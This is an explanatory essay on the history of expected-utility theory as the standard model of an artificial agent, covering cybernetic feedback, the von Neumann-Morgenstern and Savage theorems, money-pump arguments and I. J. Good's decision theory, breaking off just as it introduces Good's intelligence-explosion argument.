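# How Expected-Utility Maximization Became the Default Model of an Artificial Agent

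## Two ways to give a machine a goal

Expected-utility maximization is a rule for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. An agent that follows the rule scores every possible outcome by how good it is, weights each score by how likely the outcome is, adds up the weighted scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Economists and philosophers developed the rule with people in mind. In artificial intelligence it became the usual model of an agent, meaning any machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them toward some goal. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes, researchers often describe a possible agent's preferences with a single numerical function, and arguments that AI could be dangerous usually start from the same description.

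An older way to give a machine a goal came from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering places the field's best years between the late 1940s and the 1960s. A typical cybernetic machine has a target, acts to close the gap between the current state and the target, and then stops.

People say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20°C and that a chess program "wants" to win, but the mechanisms behind these goals have little in common. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, puts both machines on a single scale of agency, describing the thermostat as pursuing a temperature and the chess engine as pursuing checkmate by planning many moves ahead.

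### The thermostat: a target and an error

Engineers call the desired value of a controlled quantity its setpoint. The error signal is the setpoint minus the measured value, so if a thermostat is set to 20°C and measures a room temperature of T, the error is 20 − T. The thermostat runs the heater when the error is above zero.

Suppose the room starts at 17°C, the heater warms it by one degree every ten minutes, and no heat leaks out.

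| Minutes | Room temperature | Error | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17°C | 3 | on |
| 10 | 18°C | 2 | on |
| 20 | 19°C | 1 | on |
| 30 | 20°C | 0 | off |

After half an hour the thermostat has nothing left to do. It does not look for a cheaper way to hold 20°C or try to make 20°C more secure. If somebody opens a window and the room falls to 18°C, the error returns to 2 and the heater comes back on. Real thermostats let the temperature vary a little. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes one that turns the heat on a degree below the chosen temperature and off a degree above it, and leaves the heater as it is in between.

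This arrangement is a feedback loop, because the effect of the machine's action comes back to it as a new measurement. Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the book that gave the field its name, explains negative feedback with the governor of a steam engine, a pair of weighted balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, the balls rise and close the intake valves; when it slows, they fall and the valves open. The feedback is negative because it opposes what the engine is already doing. Positive feedback adds to a change instead of correcting it.

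Which of the two a machine has can depend simply on its wiring. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner. A cold room then triggers cooling, which makes the room colder and triggers more cooling. The temperature moves away from the setpoint, even though the thermostat and its setting haven't changed. Even with correct wiring, Wiener warns, a badly designed thermostat can make a house's temperature swing violently. A setpoint alone therefore does not guarantee regulation, because the feedback loop must also be wired and designed correctly.

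Cyberneticists thought negative feedback explained what it means for a machine to have a purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that only some machines have one. A clock runs in an orderly way, but not toward any particular final condition. A gun can serve its owner's purposes, but anyone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because it uses its remaining error at each moment to steer toward the target. They proposed to reserve "teleological", meaning directed at an end, for behavior controlled by this kind of error.

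Their definition does not require the machine to compare alternatives. A thermostat doesn't need to list and score possible actions or estimate how likely the heater is to work, because someone has already decided what it should do when the room is cold.

### The chess program: a score and a best move

A chess program has a harder choice, because dozens of moves may be legal and their merits depend on replies that have not happened yet. Programmers usually write an evaluation function, a formula that scores positions so that the program can compare moves. If the scores reflect the chances of winning, drawing and losing, the program is computing something close to expected utility.

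An outcome is one of the ways things could turn out, in as much detail as matters to the choice. Each action gives every outcome a probability, a number from 0 to 1, and the probabilities for any one action add up to 1. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

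EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* given *a*) × u(*o*)

Take a program with two candidate moves. A quiet move gives it a 20 percent chance of winning, 70 percent of drawing and 10 percent of losing. A sacrifice gives it 45 percent, 10 percent and 45 percent. Under ordinary chess scoring a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the sums are:

- Quiet move: 0.20 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.55
- Sacrifice: 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.50

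The program plays the quiet move. Suppose it is the last round of a tournament and only a win takes the prize, so the programmer lowers the utility of a draw to 0.1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The expected utility of the quiet move drops to 0.27 and that of the sacrifice to 0.46, so the program sacrifices.

The number given to a draw, whether 0.5 or 0.1, describes which gambles the player would accept in place of a draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to find such numbers with a choice of holidays. A traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, and offer the traveler either a guaranteed trip to Bangkok or a lottery between the other two cities. If the traveler finds the two offers equally good when the chance of Cardiff is ¾, then Bangkok has a utility of ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 =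 ¾. In the same way, a chess player who values a draw at 0.5 finds it as good as a coin flip between winning and losing. The scale is a matter of convention. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and the traveler's choices among lotteries stay the same.

The rule can also weigh many considerations at once. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a robot taxi as an example when summarizing the types of agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook. A utility-based taxi checks whether a route reaches the destination, but it also scores the routes on time, cost and comfort, and drives the one with the best overall trade-off.

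This rule has no equivalent of zero error. A maximizer chooses an action worth 0.56 over one worth 0.55, and would choose one worth 0.57 over either. It stops acting only when no available action scores higher than doing nothing.

### Calculating, or behaving "as if"

The chess program above actually does the calculations. Much of the literature on expected utility claims only that an agent behaves as if it did such calculations, whatever goes on inside it.

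The best-known defense of this weaker claim comes from the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who in 1948 used expected utility to explain why people gamble and buy insurance. They anticipated the objection that nobody consults a utility curve before buying a policy. Their reply, quoted by Starmer (2004) in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, was that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities", and that the hypothesis should be judged by the accuracy of its predictions. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behavioristic reading, on which they only represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic view and economists the behavioristic one.

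Two chess programs could always play the same moves but choose them differently. One stores utilities for winning, drawing and losing, estimates the probability of each result, and picks the move with the highest expected utility. The other looks up each position in an enormous table of moves. An observer who saw only the games could fit the same utility function to both programs, but only the first one contains that function. A programmer could change the first program's style of play by lowering the utility of a draw from 0.5 to 0.1, but would have to rewrite entries in the table to change the second's.

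The policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a real system that comes fairly close to the table. It is a trained component that takes in a board position and puts out a move. The network only reacts to the current position, yet *Agents and Devices* (2018) points out that it plays well even without the search through future positions that the full program adds. A mechanical description of the network would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. For a thermostat, the mechanical description, "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as long as the goal description, "keep the room near the setting".

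The philosopher Daniel Dennett judged descriptions of a machine's beliefs and desires solely by how well they predicted its behavior. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) observed that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the program. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the machine's goals and information. On this view, whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires makes no difference to the prediction. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a much simpler machine, the thermostat. He gave it three possible beliefs (too cold, too hot, OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that this was partly a provocation, and that one can understand a simple thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it.

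That admission suggests that talk of wants needs to be justified. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a reasonable standard. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all, so "it wants food" picks out a unity in the behavior that a physiological account would miss. The thermostat does badly by this standard, because one switch and one thermometer account for everything it does.

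"As if" descriptions have another weakness. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) points out that there is rarely only one reasonable way to treat a system as if it were an agent. Behavior alone does not separate what an agent wants from what it believes. In the chess example, an observer who sees the quiet move might conclude that the program values a draw at 0.5. But a program that values a draw at only 0.1 would make the same move if it assigned the sacrifice a 20 percent chance of winning instead of 45.

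The description may also stop fitting when circumstances change. "It acts to keep the room at 20°C" is true of the thermostat until somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead of the heater. A machine that chose its commands using a correct model of the new wiring would reverse them. *Discovering Agents* (2022) bases its definition of agency on this kind of adaptation. An installed thermostat doesn't meet the definition, since it goes on as before. The thermostat and its designers, considered as one system, do meet it, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known of the change. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning (training by numerical reward), the training process would find a new policy if the environment were different, but the finished policy, with its parameters frozen, generally would not adapt.

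This distinction is central to later disputes about AI. The main theorem in favor of expected utility shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves, in Levine's words, "as if" it were maximizing expected utility. It does not follow that the machine contains a utility function, computes with it, or would keep pursuing the same thing in new surroundings. Those conclusions require a further argument or evidence about how the machine works.

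### Why the maximizer?

One can write a target as a function to maximize. For example, if each temperature T scores −(T − 20)², the highest possible score is zero, at the setpoint of 20. A regulator and a maximizer therefore differ in the shape of the goal and the machinery that pursues it, as well as in the mathematics.

Since either form was available, it needs explaining why the maximizer became the default model of an artificial agent. There are four main explanations.

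- Consistent choice requires it, because an agent that does not act as if maximizing expected utility can end up with losses it could have avoided.
- Cold War research institutions developed this way of thinking about decisions and spread it to the fields from which AI drew.
- Programmers needed a number, since a program cannot pick the best of several options without some way to compare them.
- Writers on AI risk needed a model that would cover any goal a machine might have, and a utility function can stand for almost anything.

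Some dissent from all four explanations, arguing that setpoint regulation was a usable alternative and that the field dropped it without showing that it was worse. The four-way division is this report's own, made for convenience, and is not an established classification. More than one of the explanations can be true. For example, research money may well have spread a model that programmers would have found handy anyway.

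## The case that consistent choice implies a utility function

According to the first of the four explanations, expected utility became the default because it was correct. It holds that any agent whose choices are consistent already behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The mathematicians and economists who argued this in the 1940s and 1950s were reviving a rule that most economists had abandoned.

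Expected-utility maximization began as an answer to a puzzle about gambling. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer imagined a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The player wins one écu if tails comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* recounts that the average payoff, ½ + ½ + ½ and so on, is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Cramer suggested that the value of money to a person grows more slowly than the amount, perhaps as its square root. On that assumption the game is worth just under three écus. Daniel Bernoulli put forward the first full version of expected utility theory in 1738, and from the 1870s most economists accepted it with some reservations. In the 1920s and 1930s they came to think that utility represented only the order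 of a person's preferences. By the early 1940s the theory had few supporters left.

Ranking gambles by their average utility requires more than an ordering of the outcomes, because the spacing between the utilities must also be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 4, and another two have utilities of 0 and 5. A coin flip between the first two averages 3, and a coin flip between the other two averages 2.5. But if only the order matters, the top outcome could just as well have a utility of 10, and then the second coin flip averages 5 and ranks above the first.

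### Four axioms and a theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how people's choices among gambles could determine the spacing between the utilities they assign to outcomes. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, their 1944 book that founded game theory, stated conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximizing expected utility. They added the proof in the second edition of 1947.

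Textbooks now give four conditions, or axioms. The notation A ⪯ B means that the agent likes B at least as much as A, and A ~ B means that it likes them equally. The lottery {*p*A, (1 − *p*)B} yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise.

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity.** If A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
- **Continuity.** If A ⪯ B ⪯ C, then for some probability *p*, {*p*A, (1 − *p*)C} ~ B. Some gamble between the worst option and the best is exactly as good as the middle one.
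- **Independence.** For any C and any *p* above zero, A ⪯ B if and only if {*p*A, (1 − *p*)C} ⪯ {*p*B, (1 − *p*)C}. Mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change which side the agent prefers.

Everyday choices seem to fit continuity even when the worst option is death. The axiom looks doubtful in that case because few people think they would risk their lives for $10 at any odds. But the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and crossing carries a small risk of death.

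Independence is easy to confuse with a much worse principle, that adding the same good to two equally liked goods leaves them equally liked. Marschak (1951), in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, separates the two with a country house, a city house and a car. Someone who likes the houses equally may still prefer the country house with the car to the city house with the car, since a car is more useful in the country. Now suppose there are two urns, and 20 percent of the tickets in each win the car. The other 80 percent win the country house in one urn and the city house in the other. No ticket wins both a car and a house, so the car's usefulness in the country doesn't affect the choice, and someone who likes the houses equally should like the urns equally.

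Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents them. This means that the agent likes B at least as much as A (A ⪯ B) exactly when the expected utility of B is at least that of A. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The proof works by substitution, which an example with money can illustrate. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. Suppose a woman finds $40 for sure as good as a coin flip between $0 and $100. Then u($40) = 0.5, by the same reasoning that put Bangkok at ¾. Suppose she also finds $15 as good as a coin flip between $0 and $40, and $65 as good as a coin flip between $40 and $100. Then u($15) = 0.25 and u($65) = 0.75.

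Nobody has yet asked her about a coin flip between $15 and $65. Its expected utility is 0.5, so she ought to find it as good as $40, and the axioms require this. By independence, she can replace the $15 and the $65 with the gambles she finds equally good. That leaves a quarter chance of $0, a half chance of $40 and a quarter chance of $100. Replacing the $40 in the same way leaves even odds of $0 or $100, which she has already said is worth $40.

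The general proof does this for every lottery at once. Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent between each outcome and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance.

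### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms constrain how preferences relate to one another, but not what the preferences are for. A person who would rather lose money than win it can satisfy all four axioms, and so can an agent whose only goal is to have a room at 20°C. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a machine should be designed as a regulator or a maximizer.

A related question is whether consistency counts as rationality. Decision theory seems to advise people both to have consistent preferences and to prefer the means to their ends, and the theorem appears to make these the same advice. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry notes, there are many ways to be consistent, and surely some of them do not serve a person's true ends.

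The theorem also doesn't require an agent to calculate anything. Suppes (1981), in *The Limits of Rationality*, distinguished several ways of applying the model. A biologist might treat it as part of an organism's computing machinery and assume that it is satisfied at every instant. That version explains little, because a theorist can always adjust the beliefs and values to fit a single momentary choice. A psychologist can test the model by assuming that a person's beliefs and values stay fairly constant over time, but then needs a theory of error for the choices that don't fit. The calculations in this version are still supposed to be implicit and mostly unconscious. They are explicit only in the normative version, where someone uses the model to make an important decision.

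### Getting probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries whose probabilities are given, like the odds on a roulette wheel. Few decisions outside gambling come with known probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that their theorem assumes objective probabilities and derives subjective utilities, whereas the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

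The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had outlined such a derivation in 1926. He had to avoid a circularity, because measuring someone's utilities requires gambles with known probabilities, while inferring someone's probabilities from their bets requires knowing how much they value the stakes. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, did this with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself. Suppose a man prefers oranges to apples, but doesn't mind whether he gets an orange if the proposition is true and an apple if it is false, or the reverse. He must then think the proposition as likely to be true as false. It can therefore serve as a fair coin without assuming any numbers. One can use it to build his utility scale, then use that scale to measure how strongly he holds his other beliefs.

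*The Next Swan* retells Ramsey's example of such a measurement, in which a traveler at a crossroads is fairly sure of the way but could go and ask. Suppose that taking the wrong road would reduce the traveler's utility by 100 units, and that the traveler would ask only if the detour reduced it by 20 units or less. Asking removes the chance of error, so the traveler must put that chance at 20 percent and be 80 percent confident of the way.

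Ramsey also argued that such degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. Someone who thinks rain is 60 percent likely and no rain is also 60 percent likely will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and return $1 whatever the weather. Bookmakers call this making a book against the buyer.

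Ramsey never gave a full proof of his result, and Savage's version caught on instead. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a decision by listing the possible states of the world, the acts available, and the consequence of each act in each state. In Savage's example, a man is finishing an omelet that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside it.

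| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Savage distrusted asking people how probable they thought something was, and preferred to offer them a prize and see what they chose. Suppose a man holding a brown egg and a white egg can win a dollar by naming one that turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, then it is the one more likely, to him, to be good. One of Savage's postulates is that the size of the prize doesn't affect which egg he names. We can estimate his probability numerically by comparing bets on the egg with bets on coin tosses. If he would rather bet on the brown egg than on heads in one toss, but would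 rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on the egg, his probability that the egg is good lies between ½ and ¾. Longer series of tosses narrow this range.

The best-known of Savage's assumptions is the sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage's formal version concerns two acts that have the same consequences whenever some event fails to happen. The preference between them must depend only on their consequences if the event does happen, so changing the consequences they share must not reverse it. The principle plays the same role for Savage's acts as independence does for lotteries. He thought hardly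 any other principle of decision "finds such ready acceptance", although Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised choices in which many people violate it.

From this and his other postulates Savage proved that an agent's preferences fix a single probability P(*s*) for every state *s*, and a utility for every consequence, such that the agent ranks each act *f* by

U(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*)).

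### Savage's small worlds

Read literally, Savage's theory has a person make one decision in a lifetime, choosing a complete plan that covers every state the world might be in. He called this the "Look before you leap" principle and thought it "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its logical extreme. Nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice, people leave most decisions until they arise and consider each one within what Savage called a "small world", a simplified decision with few enough states and acts to think through.

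Reducing a decision to a small world can go wrong. Savage imagines Jones, who must choose between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. On the simplest analysis, these are three sure things. But the convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm, and buying either car would be a mistake if someone in his family is about to fall ill. Owning a convertible, which counts as a consequence in the small world, is therefore another gamble in the larger one, and any utility assigned to it already includes a guess about those later events.

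Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world, and believed the choice depended on judgment and experience. This is a serious gap in the claim that rational choice is expected-utility maximization. The theorem applies only once someone has decided which states, acts and consequences to consider, and if they decide badly, a choice that satisfies every postulate can still be a bad one.

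### From theorem to norm

A proof that consistent agents behave like maximizers does not show why anyone should be consistent. Jacob Marschak, an economist at the Cowles Commission, a research group for mathematical economics, tried to give a reason at a statistics symposium in Berkeley in the summer of 1950. His paper was titled "Why 'Should' Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize 'Moral Expectation'?", using the early probabilists' name for expected utility. He explained that he meant "should" in the sense that a builder should calculate a room's floor area by multiplying its length and width, not adding them. People often get such things wrong, and then we call them unreasonable. Marschak was describing norms and did not claim that anyone followed them.

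Statisticians had a professional reason to care, because they had begun to judge a survey by its likely profit, the value of the information less the cost of collecting it, and some were advising on business decisions. Profit depends on chance, so a firm cannot simply maximize it. The firm can maximize its average profit, but it may then take too great a risk of ruin. Marschak's remedy was a utility function that equals profit as long as the firm survives and a large negative number if it goes bankrupt.

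Suppose that bankruptcy counts as −1,000 and means a loss of $100,000. An expansion plan carries a 10 percent risk of bankruptcy and otherwise earns $200,000. A cautious plan carries a 1 percent risk and otherwise earns $150,000.

| Plan | Average profit | Expected utility (profit in thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | $170,000 | 80 |
| Stay cautious | $147,500 | 138.5 |

Although expansion has the higher average payoff, caution has the higher expected utility. Marschak extended the expected-utility rule beyond money to the choice of a profession or a wife, election tactics and military decisions.

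A firm could guard against ruin in other ways, but Marschak argued for this one from four postulates. The first combines completeness with transitivity, the second is continuity, and the third rules out an agent that is indifferent to nearly everything. The fourth is the rule from the urns, that one may substitute equally good prospects for each other inside a lottery. He showed that, given the first three, the fourth is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Anyone who finds the substitution rule more obvious than the maximizing rule therefore has a reason to accept the maximizing rule.

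Because of this equivalence, someone who is sure that maximizing is wrong has just as good a reason to reject substitution. Marschak looked for independent support in the idea that being reasonable brings better results in the long run. He could prove this only by assuming that the variation in utility shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows. He called that assumption hardly plausible and conceded that there might be no plausible conditions under which the result holds.

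Savage ran into the same difficulty. He used his postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", and he admitted that he didn't see how to refute someone who violates them and says they offend his personal taste. He could only report that when he noticed that he preferred *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and on reflection he found that he no longer held one of the three preferences.

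### The money pump

Discomfort is a weak sanction, and philosophers soon found a stronger one. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, tell the story of a Mr. S., whose department head offers him three jobs:

- full professor at $5,000
- associate professor at $5,500
- assistant professor at $6,000

Mr. S. prefers being a full professor to being an associate professor because the prestige outweighs the extra $500 he would give up, and he prefers associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. These three preferences form a cycle, though each sounds sensible by itself.

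Mr. S. would rather be an associate professor than an assistant professor, so the department head offers him the better post for $25, and he pays. He then pays another $25 to become a full professor. But Mr. S. would also rather be an assistant professor than a full one, so the department head offers to arrange that too. If Mr. S. accepts on the same terms, he is an assistant professor again and $75 poorer, and the department head can repeat the offers. Davidson and colleagues credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The name "money pump" came a decade later.

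Mr. S. could reply that he changed his mind between trades. Davidson and colleagues accepted this kind of defense because a job wanted on Monday and the same job on Tuesday may count as different options. But if every cycle could be excused this way, transitivity would rule out nothing, so they proposed treating preferences as dispositions that last for some time and single choices as evidence of them. They conceded more on completeness. A person may be unable to say whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, so they applied the axiom only within a set of options that the person can compare.

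A similar trick works against an agent that violates independence. Suppose it prefers A to B, but prefers a coin flip between B and C to a coin flip between A and C. It holds a ticket for the A-or-C flip and pays a dollar to exchange it for a ticket for the B-or-C flip. If the result is C, the agent has what its first ticket would have given it, minus a dollar. If the result is B, it pays another dollar to exchange B for A, and has what its first ticket would have given it, minus two dollars.

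An agent that foresaw the second trade might refuse the first, so later writers have looked for money pumps that work even on agents who know in advance what offers they will get. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with such arguments. If they succeed, then an agent that cares about anything at all has a reason, by its own standards, to maximize expected utility, and Marschak's appeal to intuition becomes unnecessary. Critics dispute the argument for completeness most.

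### From advice to specification

By the late 1950s, expected utility had a supporting theorem, a way to measure utilities and probabilities, and an argument that violating it carried a penalty. It became the dominant economic model of individual choice under uncertainty and, according to Moscati, remained so until at least the 1990s. Fishburn (1988) wrote in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* that researchers had widely adopted these theories as "the quintessential paradigms" of rational decision.

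Little in the theory tied it to human beings. Savage wrote of a "person", but noted that the word could cover a family, a corporation or a nation, and that the theory might even fit such units better than it fits people. Once he had established that utilities exist, he replaced each consequence, such as an omelet or a vacation, with a real number. An act became a list of numbers, one for each state, and choosing meant finding the act with the highest probability-weighted average, which is a problem a programmer can work with.

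Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and showed that suitable numbers exist. A programmer can use their theorem in reverse, by writing down the numbers first and having the machine choose the action with the highest expected utility. The machine's preferences among lotteries will then satisfy all four axioms, because that half of the "if and only if" is simple arithmetic. Savage could not refute a person who stubbornly rejected his postulates, but this problem doesn't arise with a program, because it has no prior tastes that could conflict with them.

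The consistency arguments do not show that anyone should build a machine this way, since a chess program that looks up its moves in a table can also satisfy the axioms. Savage's ideal person, unlike any computer, also knows every provable truth of mathematics, down to any digit of π, and thinks without using time or effort. Savage knew that the second assumption was "far from the truth" in complicated situations. He considered treating calculation as one more act to decide on, but suspected that this would lead to an endless regress, with each decision about how long to think requiring another. Human readers could use common sense where these idealizations failed. A machine's designer would have to replace them with procedures the machine could carry out, and would also have to choose the small world and supply the utilities. The statistician I. J. Good, one of the friends Savage thanked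 for criticism, went on to apply this kind of decision theory to machines.

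## I. J. Good's decision theory and the ultraintelligent machine

In 1952, Good defended expected-utility maximization as a complete rule of rational conduct. In 1965, he published the best-known early argument that machines could become far more intelligent than people. The 1965 argument makes no use of a maximizing agent, and the machine he had in mind was a neural network that people would teach much as they teach a child. Later writers on AI risk joined the two ideas.

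During the Second World War, Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes how the codebreakers used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to identify settings of the German Enigma machine that were too unlikely to be worth checking. Turing and Good also discussed intelligent machines and an automatic chess player there. Good remained a Bayesian, meaning that he treated probabilities as degrees of belief and revised them by this theorem.

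### A rule that counts the cost of thinking

Good's *Rational Decisions*, which opens the later collection *Good Thinking*, began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, three years before Savage's book came out. Good argued that anyone who accepts the theory of probability needs only one further principle of rational behavior, which is to maximize expected utility per unit of time. Strictly, an agent should add up utility over its whole future, giving less weight to later years because it may not live to see them. Good noted that, as people grow older, using what they know therefore becomes more important than learning more.

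Good also saw that an adviser's utilities may differ from those of the person advised. A consultant who recommends an invention to a firm will look bad if it fails, and so may be tempted to act against the firm's interests. He proposed that the consultant supply only the probabilities, and that the firm make the decision and take responsibility for it.

A more general difficulty is that the rule takes time to follow, and in an emergency a quick random choice is better than none. Good used the term "Type II" rationality for maximizing expected utility while counting the time and effort of thinking as a loss. Suppose the chess program from the first section has found its quiet move, worth 0.55. Another minute of search would on average turn up a move worth 0.57, but losing the minute would lower the program's later chances by 0.03. The program should keep searching if time and effort are ignored,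 but by the Type II standard it should play the quiet move now, because searching would leave it with an expected 0.54.

Chess also shows why the time and effort that thinking takes affect probabilities. Nothing on the board is hidden, so a perfect reasoner would already know the result, but a real player's estimate of the chance of winning changes with thought alone. Good called such estimates "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities. Savage's ideal person, who knows every provable truth, would not need them.

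Good had a practical response to Savage's regress of decisions about how long to think. He proposed that the time to decide depends mostly on how urgent the matter is and how fast information is still coming in. This doesn't end the regress, since one could still ask how long to spend estimating that rate, but a programmer can work with a rough stopping rule. AI researchers later studied the problem under the name of bounded optimality.

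Good also departed from Savage by letting a degree of belief be a range, because he thought that people often cannot say which of two events is more probable. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 30 and 50 percent. A ticket that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if it rains then has an expected gain between −10 and +10 cents, so the rule doesn't determine whether to buy it. Good's rational agent can therefore be unable to rank two options, which violates the completeness axiom.

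### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

In a short 1967 note, Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Savage's omelet example can illustrate it.

Suppose the sixth egg has a 90 percent chance of being good, and the cook can first put it in water, where rotten eggs tend to float. Out of 100 such eggs, 78 are good and sink, 12 are good and float, 2 are rotten and sink, and 8 are rotten and float. The table gives made-up utilities for each act and the total utility of doing that act with every egg in the group.

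| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | 80 eggs that sink | 20 eggs that float | All 100 eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | 10 | 0 | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Break into a saucer | 9 | 7 | 716 | 164 | 880 |
| Throw away | 7 | 8 | 562 | 148 | 710 |

Without the test, the cook must treat all the eggs alike and does best by using the bowl, for a total of 900, or 9 per egg. With the test, the cook can use the bowl for eggs that sink and the saucer for eggs that float, for a total of 780 + 164 = 944, or 9.44 per egg.

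The general proof is the same comparison. For each act *j* and each possible result *k* of the observation, let *g*(*j*, *k*) be the sum, over all states, of the probability that the state and the result both occur times the utility of the act in that state. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*)

The left side is the value of looking first and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks first can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result. In the cook's case the test is worth 0.44, so if fetching the water is more trouble than that, the cook should skip the test.

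The proof shows that a maximizer has a reason to gather any free information that might change its choice, whatever its goal. The theorem is thus an early and exact case of a claim that Steve Omohundro and others later made about AI, that some things are useful for almost any goal.

The guarantee applies only to the agent's expected utility, calculated from its own probabilities. A good egg may float, in which case the test leads the cook to wash a saucer unnecessarily. In another paper in *Good Thinking*, Good pointed out that someone who knows more than the agent may see that a little new evidence will harm the agent. An onlooker who knew that this egg was good and would float would expect the cook to lose a point by testing it.

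Skyrms lists further conditions. The observation must not spoil the thing observed, as lighting a match to check that it is dry uses up the match. The agent must also expect to learn and choose sensibly afterward. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals, so he would do better to decide before the experiment.

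The theorem can also fail if an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world. In Newcomb's problem, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Suppose she first offers a free look inside to a player who treats choices as evidence. After looking, the player would take both boxes whatever was inside, because leaving the $1,000 would gain nothing. But being someone who will take both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the player declines to look. Savage's theory, which Good used, doesn't treat choices as evidence of this kind.

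Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler describes the traditional Bayesian reply, that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. The disagreement is partly over what counts as cost-free. One could count the prisoner's loss of judgment as a cost of the experiment, but this protects the theorem by narrowing the cases it covers.

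### The intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument about what would happen next has five steps:

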